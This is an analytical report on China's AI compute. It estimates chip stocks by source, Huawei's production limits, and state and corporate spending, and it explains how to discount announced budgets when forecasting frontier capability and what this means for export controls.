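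Software can matter even more. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Those Ascends would still count in full towards China's total compute. Software and memory also affect how fast capacity grows. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6× over the same period.

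### How analysts count the chips

The easiest chips to count are those that Nvidia and AMD sold to China legally, because both companies publish accounts. Customs records can fill some gaps, since nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan. But trading partners' records don't always match. China recorded $3.8 billion (about 27 billion yuan) of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

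Analysts estimate the production of Chinese-made chips from estimates of how many wafers a factory processes, how many working chips each wafer yields and how much memory is available for them. They can also estimate a company's compute from its electricity use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* used this method to estimate that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents.

Another method is to examine data centres one at a time. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia to measure the cooling equipment on four buildings, and calculated that it could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Three of the buildings appeared to be running. They inferred from Huawei's sales about four months before each one opened that the three held about 105,000 Ascend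 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e (90% range 36,000 to 141,000).

Of the other Chinese sites examined, only two are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger's compute. The largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much compute as Horinger. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that China has three of the 60 or so largest AI data centres running or under construction.

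Smuggled chips are the hardest to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) starts with indictments and news investigations, which allege that smugglers diverted chips totaling almost 300,000 H100e by the end of 2025. The true total depends on how much smuggling goes undetected. If investigators found 80% of it, the total would be a quarter higher than what they found, but if they found 10%, it would be ten times as high. Epoch AI combined this evidence with reports on Chinese chip dealers and estimated a total of 660,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

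### China's total and its share of the world's

ChinaTalk's estimate, from the spring of 2026, is the most complete public count by source of supply.

| How China gets the compute | Central estimate, H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips abroad, used over the internet | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
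| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

ChinaTalk's companion demand-side analysis estimated how much compute China's developers would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at 2.8 million H100e. The two analysts didn't share their results until they had finished, but the demand-side estimate involves much more guesswork, so the match may be partly luck.

Without chips abroad, ChinaTalk's total falls to about 1.8 million H100e. Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e is, by its account, roughly a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 2 million. A comment on the ChinaTalk article cites a figure of 1,590 exaflops for the same date, from an official speech. If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100e. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI share some sales data, but the official figure presumably comes from a separate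 count, so the compute inside China at the end of 2025 was probably about 1.6 to 2 million H100e.

The world then had about 20 million H100e, which would put China's share at 8–10%, or about 14% counting the chips it uses abroad. Google alone held around 5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*.

The latest estimate also puts China's share of the world's AI compute at about 10%. SunMedia's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on a customs-based study by Epoch AI, says that the United States has acquired 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022, and 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026. China has 18% of the chips but about 10% of the compute, so its average accelerator is about half as fast as the average elsewhere. It is unclear how the study treats Huawei's chips, which a count of Taiwanese packaging would miss.

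Higher figures usually measure something else. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) cites Epoch AI for a Chinese share of 15%, which probably comes from an older list of known clusters. *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li Xuanmin, 2026) reports that the Chinese academician Wu Hequan gave 21% for China and 46% for the United States in September 2026. His figures cover all computing capacity, not just AI.

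### How many chips Huawei can make

Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the domestic compute in ChinaTalk's estimate. The other designers have shipped many chips, but most are slow. Alibaba's chip company, for example, had sold about 470,000, which together provide only 70,500 H100e.

Analysts agree that Huawei's output is tiny compared with Nvidia's.

| Source | Huawei's output in 2026 | Comparison |
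|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million chips (880,000 H100e) | Under 4% of Nvidia's |
| Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) | 2 million chips | 4% of Nvidia's |
| Institute for Progress | 62,000–160,000 B300-equivalents | 1–2% of US output |

CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* used deliberately high assumptions. It assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, which was twice the highest public estimate at the time but about what Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made. CFR still calculated that Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's would fall to 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's chips are improving so quickly. The third estimate, cited by David Feith of the Hudson Institute, comes to between 155,000 and 400,000 H100e at 2.5 H100e per B300, well below Epoch AI's figure.

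Some reports count dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, instead of finished chips. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reports that Huawei plans to make up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026. Huawei's main accelerators contain two dies each, so that would be enough for about 800,000 accelerators, not 1.6 million.

SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's dies, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines because of export controls. Its best process in mass production fits half as many transistors into a given area as the one TSMC will use for Nvidia's next chips. SMIC also gets fewer working dies from each wafer. Large dies make this worse, because one defect can ruin the whole die. In a simple model, the share that works is

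yield = e^(−area × defects per unit area).

If SMIC's wafers had 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 26% of the 910C's 6.65-square-centimetre dies would work, compared with 45% of the roughly 4-square-centimetre dies in Huawei's newer Ascend 950. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei made the newer dies smaller. Production is also slow. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JPMorgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend, compared with about three at TSMC for similar chips.

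Still, SMIC could probably make many more dies than Huawei can use. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC's advanced capacity will grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of it for Ascends, it could make tens of millions of dies a year. But phone chips and other accelerators compete for the same wafers. Cambricon, for example, aims to make 500,000 accelerators in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

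The tightest limit at present is the very fast memory that accelerators need, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI breaks down Huawei's expected output for 2026 by the memory it uses:

- 750,000 chips use slower memory that isn't HBM.
- 430,000 use foreign HBM that was stockpiled before export controls or smuggled in during 2025.
- 240,000 use Chinese HBM.
- 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM.

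The stockpile should run out in 2026. CXMT, a memory maker that the Big Fund backed, is expanding its HBM production, but with Chinese HBM alone Huawei would make only about 1 million H100e in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. By then, Huawei's main problem will be the speed of its chips. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei could smuggle in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied, it would reach only 11% of Nvidia's output.

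Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030 under Epoch AI's most optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories. That is more than six times China's current stock, but at most 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

### Imports and the rule for state-funded data centres

Permission to import foreign chips can matter as much as a year of Huawei's production. In November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and that the US Commerce Department had approved more than 879,000. If all the approved chips were H200s, they would equal about 880,000 H100e, the same as Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output.

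However, the approved chips may not have been delivered. The records are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The Chinese government has also blocked some imports. SCMP's *China's AI ascent leaves Trump stark choice* reports that China began a security investigation into the H20 that worked as an import ban, then kept its market closed when Washington permitted sales of the H200.

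Beijing has also restricted which chips public money can buy. In November 2025, two sources told Reuters that the government had ordered new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips (Free Malaysia Today, *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*, 2025). Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed and cancel plans to buy more, while regulators would decide case by case on projects further along. One private company had to suspend a project in the north-west where it had planned to use Nvidia chips. The sources didn't know whether the order applied nationwide.

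The same story reports that Chinese AI data centres have drawn more than 700 billion yuan ($100 billion) in state funding since 2021, based on government tenders. That figure is hard to reconcile with Reuters' July 2025 review, which found about 40 billion yuan ($5.5 billion) of state spending from 2023 to mid-2025. The larger figure may include the full planned cost of projects that received only some public money.

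If the order applies widely, a developer that accepts state funding may have to give up the chips it would prefer. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. The order gives Huawei and its rivals guaranteed customers, which may help them improve their software. But they can't make more chips until they have more memory, so for now the order may mainly determine who gets the existing supply.

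### Company spending and state funds

Large companies spend far more on China's AI infrastructure than the state's investment funds do. Researchers at Renmin University expected leading technology companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the three state-owned telecom operators, to invest 490 billion yuan ($68 billion) in AI in 2025, up from about 310 billion ($43 billion) in 2024, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*. Here is how those totals compare with the sums in earlier sections.

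| Money | Billion yuan | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading technology companies and telecom operators, AI | 490 | 2025 | Forecast spending |
| Alibaba, cloud and AI hardware | 380 | 2025–2027 | Announced |
| Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, all purposes | 136 | Second quarter of 2026 | Spent |
| Guidance funds, all industries | 229.9 | 2024 | Committed |
| Internet regulator's fund, all industries | 30.1 | 2017 to October 2026 | Paid in |
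| National AI fund | 5.4 | First 21 months | Traceable investments |

The national AI fund's traceable investments average about 3 billion yuan ($450 million) a year, less than 1% of what the companies were expected to spend. The guidance funds' commitments look closer to the companies' spending, but they cover every industry. If AI received 23% of them, the share Beraja and colleagues found for earlier years using a very loose definition of AI, it would get about 53 billion yuan ($7 billion).

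The telecom operators are state-owned, so the 490 billion yuan includes a good deal of public money from outside the funds, though the forecast doesn't list that money separately.

American companies spend several times as much as Chinese ones. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about 4.5 trillion yuan ($650 billion) in 2026. At their second-quarter rate, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu would spend about an eighth of that in a year. China has about a seventh as much AI compute as America, so company spending is a fairly good guide to the difference in compute. The comparison is rough because the Chinese total omits ByteDance and both totals include investment in things other than AI compute.

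### Who owns the chips behind the leading models

Chinese developers rarely publish where they trained a model or what they paid, but there is enough evidence to identify the main source of money for several of the largest. Alibaba pays for its own data centres and designs some of its own chips. ByteDance rents nearly all its data-centre space in China and also uses Nvidia chips abroad. It uses a cluster with the American company Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, which is ChinaTalk's largest single uncertainty about compute abroad. Tencent and Alibaba also have projects in South-East Asia. The American licences also suggest that private companies are the buyers. They cover 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

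Openly state-owned investors provided about a fifth of the money DeepSeek raised in 2026. In April, before its first funding round, the company announced a move to Huawei chips. This was a change for the industry, since CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) found that only two of the models it counted as developed exclusively in China had been trained on Chinese chips. State investment in Chinese accelerators had therefore contributed very little to the country's best models by then, though it may contribute more from now on.

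Chips rented abroad make up more than a third of ChinaTalk's total and are its least certain part. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the possible amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The upper figure is more a limit than a realistic estimate, because it is close to all the compute American cloud companies would have left after supplying American labs.

The delay in reaching this capacity from China seems unlikely to stop Chinese developers from using it for large training runs, though ChinaTalk cites it as a reason to doubt that they can. The accelerators in a training run need fast connections to each other, but an engineer in Beijing can start a run in Johor and check on it without slowing it down. A commenter on the ChinaTalk article suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle.

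### How far Chinese models trail

Brookings puts the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind the American frontier. China compares better when only models with freely downloadable weights are counted, but that excludes the strongest American models, whose developers keep the weights private. Among the downloadable models, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked highest on 3 December 2026 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

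Chip counts alone would suggest a longer delay. Pilz and colleagues found that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1 times a year since 2010. If a country's models depended only on its compute, one with a seventh as much as the leader would be behind by

12 × ln(7) ÷ ln(4.1) ≈ 17 months.

Comparing the largest data centres, where the ratio is 14, gives a delay of 22 months. The actual delay seems shorter, though "several months or more" is too vague to tell by how much.

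One explanation, from RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), is that export controls affect a country's whole AI industry more easily than any single training run. China's 2.8 million H100e is more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025, so a Chinese developer that got a large enough share could still train a strong model. The shortage would instead mean fewer experiments and less capacity to serve users. Chinese developers can also learn what works from published research, which saves them some of the compute that others used to find out.

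Spending is an even less reliable guide to what a developer can do than a chip count. DeepSeek had become China's most famous developer before it took any outside investment, while the cities and counties that paid for idle data centres got no frontier model from them. A budget doesn't show whether a developer can get good chips, and neither a budget nor a chip count shows whether it has people who know how to use them.

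## Using announced budgets in forecasts of frontier capability

Suppose a Chinese province announces an AI fund of 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion). To estimate what that could mean for frontier models, a forecaster has to trace the money through several steps, each of which usually reduces the amount. The table shows these steps for an imaginary fund three years after its launch. The sums are made up, but several of the reductions resemble those in real funds.

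| Step | Billion yuan left | What happened to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 100 | – |
| Committed | 60 | Outside investors didn't join |
| Paid in | 30 | The manager hasn't called for it yet |
| Spent on AI, narrowly defined | 9 | It went to other industries or is still in the bank |
| Spent on accelerators | 4.5 | It paid for buildings, power supply and staff |
| Delivered | 4 | The chips are still on order |
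| In use | 1.6 | The chips are idle |
| Available to one capable developer | 0.4 | Other customers use them, or they are in the wrong place |

Some of this money will never reach frontier AI, while some is only delayed. The manager may still call for the unpaid 30 billion yuan, so a ten-year forecast should discount it less than a one-year forecast.

Company spending skips most of these steps. Alibaba announced 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) for cloud and AI hardware over three years, or about 127 billion a year. It invested 126 billion yuan ($18 billion) in the year to March 2026, mostly in cloud computing and data centres, according to BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026). A forecast based on the announcement would have been almost exactly right for that year.

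### A formula for usable compute

The steps reduce to a short formula:

usable compute = min(money for accelerators ÷ unit price, accelerators obtainable) × utilisation × share one developer can reach

Here "min" means the smaller of the two quantities in brackets. A buyer can't get more accelerators than it can pay for, or more than sellers can supply.

Suppose 100,000 accelerators are available at 140,000 yuan ($21,000) each. A buyer with 7 billion yuan can get 50,000 of them, and a buyer with 14 billion can get all 100,000. A buyer with 28 billion can also get only 100,000, so the second 14 billion buys no more accelerators, even if the government has firmly committed it.

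In a real market, the extra money would push up the price of chips or take them away from another buyer, but the country's total number of chips would stay the same. If a state-owned operator outbids a frontier developer, a bigger state budget could even leave that developer with less compute.

Tencent's spending suggests this limit matters in practice. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* reports that the company cut its capital spending by 25% in one year because it couldn't get enough chips. Tencent hadn't run out of money, since by the second quarter of 2026 it was spending 176% more than a year earlier.

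Governments can change the supply of chips much faster than factories can, and a forecast based only on Chinese budgets would miss such a change. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more compute than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029.

### The 2 trillion yuan plan

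On 9 June 2026 Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported that China was preparing to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years. Unnamed sources said the planning ministry and other agencies were drafting the plan, and that China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of the sites. Chinese suppliers such as Huawei would provide at least 80% of the technology, including AI chips.

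Most of the money would come from government debt, including ultra-long treasury bonds, and from state funds for strategic industries. Bank loans and private capital would supply the rest. The total excludes what companies such as Alibaba and Tencent spend on their own data centres. Including work on the power grid could bring the total to 5 trillion yuan ($740 billion) or more. The sources said discussions were at an early stage and the details could change.

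The headline figure may not have been new. Trivium China (2026), a research firm that follows Chinese policy, pointed out that officials had given the same number 18 months earlier. *National data infra design underway* (Fan, 2025) reported that in January 2025 the deputy head of the National Data Administration said data infrastructure would attract about 400 billion yuan ($55 billion) of direct investment a year, or 2 trillion over five years. That projection covered investment from every source, whereas Bloomberg's sources described a plan that the state would mostly pay for. The matching totals make Trivium's reading plausible but don't prove it. If it is right, anyone who added $295 billion to a forecast in June 2026 was adding investment that had already been projected in January 2025.

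Officials have since discussed the network without confirming the sum. Nine days after Bloomberg's report, a planning ministry spokesperson said that market forces would play "a decisive role" in building it, according to China Daily's *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (2026). That seems hard to reconcile with a plan financed mainly by government bonds. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) dates the central decision to include computing among six national infrastructure networks to April. In October, Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026) reported new central guidelines that include the network. Both articles report its progress in terms of computing capacity and transmission links, and neither gives a national budget. The 2 trillion yuan therefore barely qualifies for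 the first row of the table.

Spread evenly, the plan would come to 400 billion yuan ($59 billion) a year, about a twelfth of the 4.9 trillion yuan ($725 billion) that Bloomberg says leading American companies set aside for AI in 2026. Even so, Chinese chipmakers may not be able to supply enough chips to use the money. If half of each year's money went on accelerators and four-fifths of that on Chinese ones, Chinese accelerators would get 160 billion yuan ($24 billion) a year. Huawei expects to earn about $12 billion (81 billion yuan) from AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, so buying all the AI chips it sells at 2026 prices would take only about half of that amount.

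### A low case and a high case

The estimate of how much compute one developer might get from the plan by the end of 2030 depends on eight assumptions. Compute is again in H100 equivalents (H100e).

| Assumption | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent by the end of 2030 | 1.2 trillion yuan | 2 trillion yuan |
| Share spent on accelerators | 50% | 60% |
| Price per H100e | 270,000 yuan ($40,000) | 92,000 yuan ($13,600) |
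| Huawei's total output, 2026–2030 | 5 million H100e | 28 million H100e |
| Share of that output the plan can buy | 25% | 50% |
| Foreign chips | None | 20% of the plan's compute |
| Utilisation | 30% | 60% |
| Share one developer can reach | 5% | 20% |

The low estimate of spending is 60% of the announced sum, because guidance funds had commitments for roughly that share of their targets at the end of 2024. That may be too low for a plan financed by treasury bonds, but this plan was still a draft in mid-2026.

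ByteDance's budget is a useful comparison for the share spent on accelerators. The company planned 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) of capital spending for 2026, about half of it for AI chips, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance Plans RMB 160 Billion in Capital Spending for 2026* (2025). ChinaTalk estimates that a large Chinese data centre costs $2.4 billion (17 billion yuan) to build and almost $4.2 billion (29 billion yuan) to equip with Huawei's computing systems, which make up 63% of the combined cost. Goldman Sachs says Chinese companies have traditionally spent 50 to 75% of their capital budgets on foreign chips alone.

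The high price comes from Epoch AI, which assumes that Huawei's Ascend 950DT will cost about $20,000 and provide half the computing speed of an H100. The low price is an average, calculated by dividing Huawei's expected 2026 revenue by Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output, 880,000 H100e. Huawei's cheaper chips, which have slower memory, bring that average down.

Huawei's output is the most uncertain supply assumption. In the low case it stays at about 1 million H100e a year, which is what Epoch AI expects for 2028 if Huawei can use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. In the high case it doubles every year from 0.9 million in 2026 to about 14 million in 2030, within the range Epoch AI gives under its most optimistic assumptions about memory. Other Chinese designers would add some supply, but they compete for the same factories and memory. In both cases the plan's share of the output is a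 guess, because Alibaba, ByteDance and others will want these chips too.

The low case excludes foreign chips because Beijing reportedly told state-funded data centres in November 2025 to use only Chinese ones. The low utilisation figure is slightly below the official estimate for 2025, and the high figure matches the government's goal. The low figure for one developer's share is based on Huawei's Horinger campus, which has roughly 5% of the AI compute inside China, and the high figure is based on ByteDance, which has a fifth of the country's data-centre capacity. Both cases assume that prices stay constant and that chips last until the end of 2030, though ChinaTalk budgets for only three years of use.

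In the low case, the money would pay for

1.2 trillion × 0.5 ÷ 270,000 ≈ 2.2 million H100e,

but the plan could obtain only 5 million × 0.25 = 1.25 million. Chip supply is the smaller term, so

usable compute = 1.25 million × 0.3 × 0.05 ≈ 19,000 H100e.

In the high case, the money would pay for

2 trillion × 0.6 ÷ 92,000 ≈ 13 million H100e.

The plan could obtain 14 million from Huawei, and 17.5 million once foreign chips make up a fifth of the total. This time money is the smaller term, so

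usable compute = 13 million × 0.6 × 0.2 ≈ 1.6 million H100e.

The high result is more than 80 times the low one. Even in the high case, the plan's purchases over five years come to a little over half of the 23 million H100e that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026 alone. Counting idle time for both, the developer could reach 2.6 million H100e, compared with about 1.7 million for OpenAI at the end of 2025.

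### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The middle column starts from the low case and replaces a single low value with the high one, and the last column does the reverse.

| Assumption changed | Effect on the low case | Effect on the high case |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent | None | −40% |
| Share spent on accelerators | None | −17% |
| Price per H100e | None | −66% |
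| Huawei's total output | +78% | −76% |
| Share of output the plan can buy | +78% | −33% |
| Foreign chips | +25% | None |
| Utilisation | +100% | −50% |
| Share one developer can reach | +300% | −75% |

The share of the computing that one developer can use matters most in the low case, and about as much as Huawei's output in the high case. Reports of the plan give almost no information about this share. A network that gives hospitals, factories and city governments a little computing each could meet all of the plan's official aims without helping anyone train a frontier model. Bloomberg's sources described an aim of this kind, which is to spread AI through healthcare, transport and city management.

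Doubling the announced budget to 4 trillion yuan would add nothing in the low case and about a third in the high case before the chips ran out. How much the budget matters therefore depends on the chip supply, which a forecaster should estimate first.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In July 2018 VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general, said that China's total spending on AI systems had been $12 billion (about 83 billion yuan) in 2017 and would reach at least $70 billion (480 billion yuan) by 2020. She didn't explain how she got these figures or say that the money was public, but commentators often treated it as government research spending. One article compared the $70 billion with the $4 billion that the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research.

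Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, tested that reading against Chinese budget data. They began with the 436.7 billion yuan ($63.3 billion) that the finance ministry reported for civilian research and development in 2018, then used grant records and funding calls to estimate how much of it went to AI. They put AI's share of basic research spending at 1 to 3%. Their estimate for applied research and development was 3 to 10%, depending on whether they counted robotics and "smart" systems or only projects that named AI or its methods. They added a very rough allowance for military research, based on science spending that the ministry hadn't itemised.

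Acharya and Arnold estimated that the Chinese government spent 13.5 to 57.5 billion yuan ($2.0 to 8.4 billion) on AI research in 2018. Public spending would have had to grow at least eightfold in two years to reach $70 billion by 2020. They had very low confidence in the exact figures, but they judged it highly unlikely that the government was spending tens of billions of dollars a year.

They also made a separate estimate for guidance funds, working down from the announced totals much as the imaginary example does:

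- 48 funds that seemed relevant to AI had targets of $628 billion (4.3 trillion yuan).
- If they had raised a third of that, like guidance funds in general, they held at most $209 billion (1.4 trillion yuan).
- If they invested a fifth of it each year, as the Big Fund had, they invested about $40 billion (280 billion yuan) in 2018.
- If they were twice as focused on AI as the state's research programmes, between $2 billion and $8 billion (14 to 55 billion yuan) went to AI.

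So at most about 1% of the announced total reached AI companies that year. Acharya and Arnold called these assumptions generous, but later evidence leaves some room for doubt. Beraja and colleagues traced 1.2 trillion yuan to AI firms, mostly over a decade, which averages well above $8 billion a year. Their much looser definition of an AI firm probably explains a large part of the difference, but forecasters could still discount announced budgets too much.

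Bank of America made a different kind of mistake in 2025. It expected China's AI capital spending to reach 600 to 700 billion yuan ($84 to 98 billion) that year, with the government supplying as much as 400 billion ($56 billion), according to Fintech News Hong Kong. If the government had supplied the full 400 billion, other sources would have supplied the remaining 200 to 300 billion yuan.

Companies appear to have spent much more than that. The credit rating agency Moody's puts 2025 capital spending by China's leading technology companies at about $65 billion, or 470 billion yuan (Caixin Global, 2026). The figure covers all purposes, but even if a third had nothing to do with AI, the rest would exceed 300 billion yuan. The Renmin University forecast of 490 billion yuan for technology companies and telecom operators was much closer to what companies spent, though the two figures may cover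 different companies.

No published total shows what the government spent on AI in 2025. The procurement documents that Reuters reviewed listed 12.4 billion yuan ($1.7 billion) for computing centres in roughly the first half of the year, a small fraction of the bank's 400 billion. The bank's figure equals the yearly investment that the National Data Administration had projected that January. The match could be a coincidence, but if the figure came from that projection, investment from all sources was relabelled as a government budget.

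Forecasts of physical capacity, by contrast, have been too low. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that the research firm IDC projected 1,037 exaflops of AI computing in China at the end of 2025 and 2,782 by 2028. The official total reached 1,882 exaflops by March 2026 and 2,185 by June, more than three-quarters of the projection for 2028. The increase in the year to June was equivalent to about 1.4 million H100s, far more than Huawei can have made, so imported chips or better counting of existing centres must explain much of it. Many of the chips are idle, but a forecaster who dismissed every Chinese announcement as empty would have missed one of the fastest expansions in the world.

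### Announcements outside China

Forecasts need to treat Europe's announced budgets with similar care. In February 2025 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, announced InvestAI, with a headline total of €200 billion (about 1.5 trillion yuan, or $207 billion). Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of that, and the Commission wanted to add €50 billion. The total included a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", which are very large computing sites. Like the trillion yuan of China's national venture fund, the €200 billion combined public money with money expected from others. It would make sense to add this money to a forecast of European compute only as investors sign contracts for sites and chips.

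American companies also have a gap between promises and capacity. Moody's counts about $1.2 trillion (8.1 trillion yuan) in data-centre lease commitments by the six largest cloud companies, but leases worth more than $820 billion (5.6 trillion yuan) of that haven't started. These are signed contracts, so the gap is mostly a delay, unlike a fund's shortfall against its target.

### When an announcement deserves weight

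The best argument for taking a Chinese announcement seriously is that other people act on it. Shares in GDS, a Chinese data-centre company, rose by as much as 12% in early trading after Bloomberg's report, and those of its rival Vnet rose 17%. Higher share prices make it easier for such companies to raise money, even if the state never spends what the report described. Fang and colleagues found that cities tend to adopt the central government's priorities. An announcement can therefore also redirect spending that appears in no national budget.

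Public money may become more important as companies stretch their finances. Moody's expects China's leading technology companies to spend $140 to 165 billion (about 950 billion to 1.1 trillion yuan) a year in 2026 and 2027, and says several could spend more cash than they bring in. They make smaller profits than their American rivals and pay more to raise money from shareholders. If chips became plentiful, cheap state finance would let these companies buy more of them. Wang's argument that funding is not the binding constraint therefore depends on the chip shortage continuing.

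Money can also ease that shortage over time. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 but only 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese memory factories expand. The Big Fund helped pay for some of those factories, and a guaranteed market for Chinese chips gives their owners another reason to expand. In May 2026, nine types of Chinese AI chip passed a security review that opens more of that market to those chips.

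But narrowing the gap in memory won't narrow the gap in compute by as much. Nvidia gets almost three times as much compute as Huawei from each gigabyte of memory, and Epoch AI expects that advantage to grow to nine times by 2028. Past growth in Huawei's output is also a poor guide to what state investment achieved. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei's shipments rose from 507,000 accelerators in 2024 to 805,000 in 2025, but the company relied on a stockpile of more than 2.9 million dies that TSMC had made in violation of export controls. A forecaster who credited the whole increase to Chinese factories would have expected them to sustain growth that came partly from TSMC's dies.

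Forecasters also risk counting each new announcement as an addition to the last. In 2022 a planning ministry official said that investment in fields related to big data centres would exceed 3 trillion yuan ($471 billion) between 2021 and 2025, according to China Daily (2022). The 2 trillion yuan plan for the following five years is smaller, though it probably covers less. It could be new spending, a continuation of existing spending or a cut, and the headline doesn't show which.

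### Rules for one, three and ten years

For a forecast over any horizon, it helps to divide the announced total by the number of years it covers, check whether the same figure appeared in older announcements, and find out who is providing the money. The 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) plan comes to $59 billion a year over five years, and officials may already have projected much of that in January 2025.

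A new state budget should barely change a forecast one year ahead, because a new data centre usually takes longer than that to build. A better forecast starts with the chips already installed and adds expected deliveries, estimated from Huawei's memory supply and from import licences that have led to actual shipments. Companies' quarterly spending is a useful check. Money that goes straight to a frontier developer is an exception. DeepSeek could use its 2026 funding to rent accelerators within months, but unless they were idle or abroad, another Chinese customer would lose access to them.

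In a three-year forecast, a budget should count once it has a named source of money, a site, a chip supplier and a tenant. Forecasters can then apply the formula, using the number of chips that will be obtainable rather than the number the money could buy. They should also consider who would otherwise have had those chips. If a state-owned operator buys 100,000 Ascends that ByteDance would have bought, the national total doesn't change and frontier training may have fewer chips. Unless there is good evidence that chip supply will grow faster than Epoch AI expects, doubling a state data-centre budget should barely change a three-year forecast.

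For a ten-year forecast, spending on memory, chip factories and the machines inside them matters most, because a factory built in 2027 may still be running in 2036, when accelerators bought in 2027 will be obsolete. The two cases for Huawei's output in 2030 differ by a factor of 14, while those for the plan's spending differ by a factor of less than two, so a forecaster learns more by tracking the factories than by refining the budget estimate. Two results would justify a much higher forecast: Huawei producing well over 1 million H100e in 2028 using only Chinese memory, and its first accelerators with stacked layers of logic, due in 2030, arriving on time and in large numbers.

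## What the spending record means for compute governance

Governments that want to slow or steer Chinese AI can restrict sales of chips and chipmaking machines, rentals of chips abroad, or investment. They can also monitor large data centres, through their own laws or an international agreement. China can use state money to avoid the effects of some of these measures much more easily than others.

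### Export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment

Before 2018, American rules let companies throughout the chip industry sell a range of products and services in China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, has restricted a growing range of advanced chips and chipmaking machines. Under a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), BIS reviews sales of some chips to China case by case. The seller must certify that the sale won't delay any American customer's order, so a Chinese buyer can't use state money to get those chips ahead of American customers.

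Controls on finished chips matter most to private developers. In November 2025, Beijing reportedly told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese chips, so tighter American limits would affect them little.

Controls on equipment affect the state's funds more directly. The Big Fund mostly backs chip factories, which can't buy ASML's best lithography machines however much money the state provides. The fund can pay for older machines, or for Chinese companies to develop replacements. Wang lists the toolmakers NAURA and Piotech among the fund's investments.

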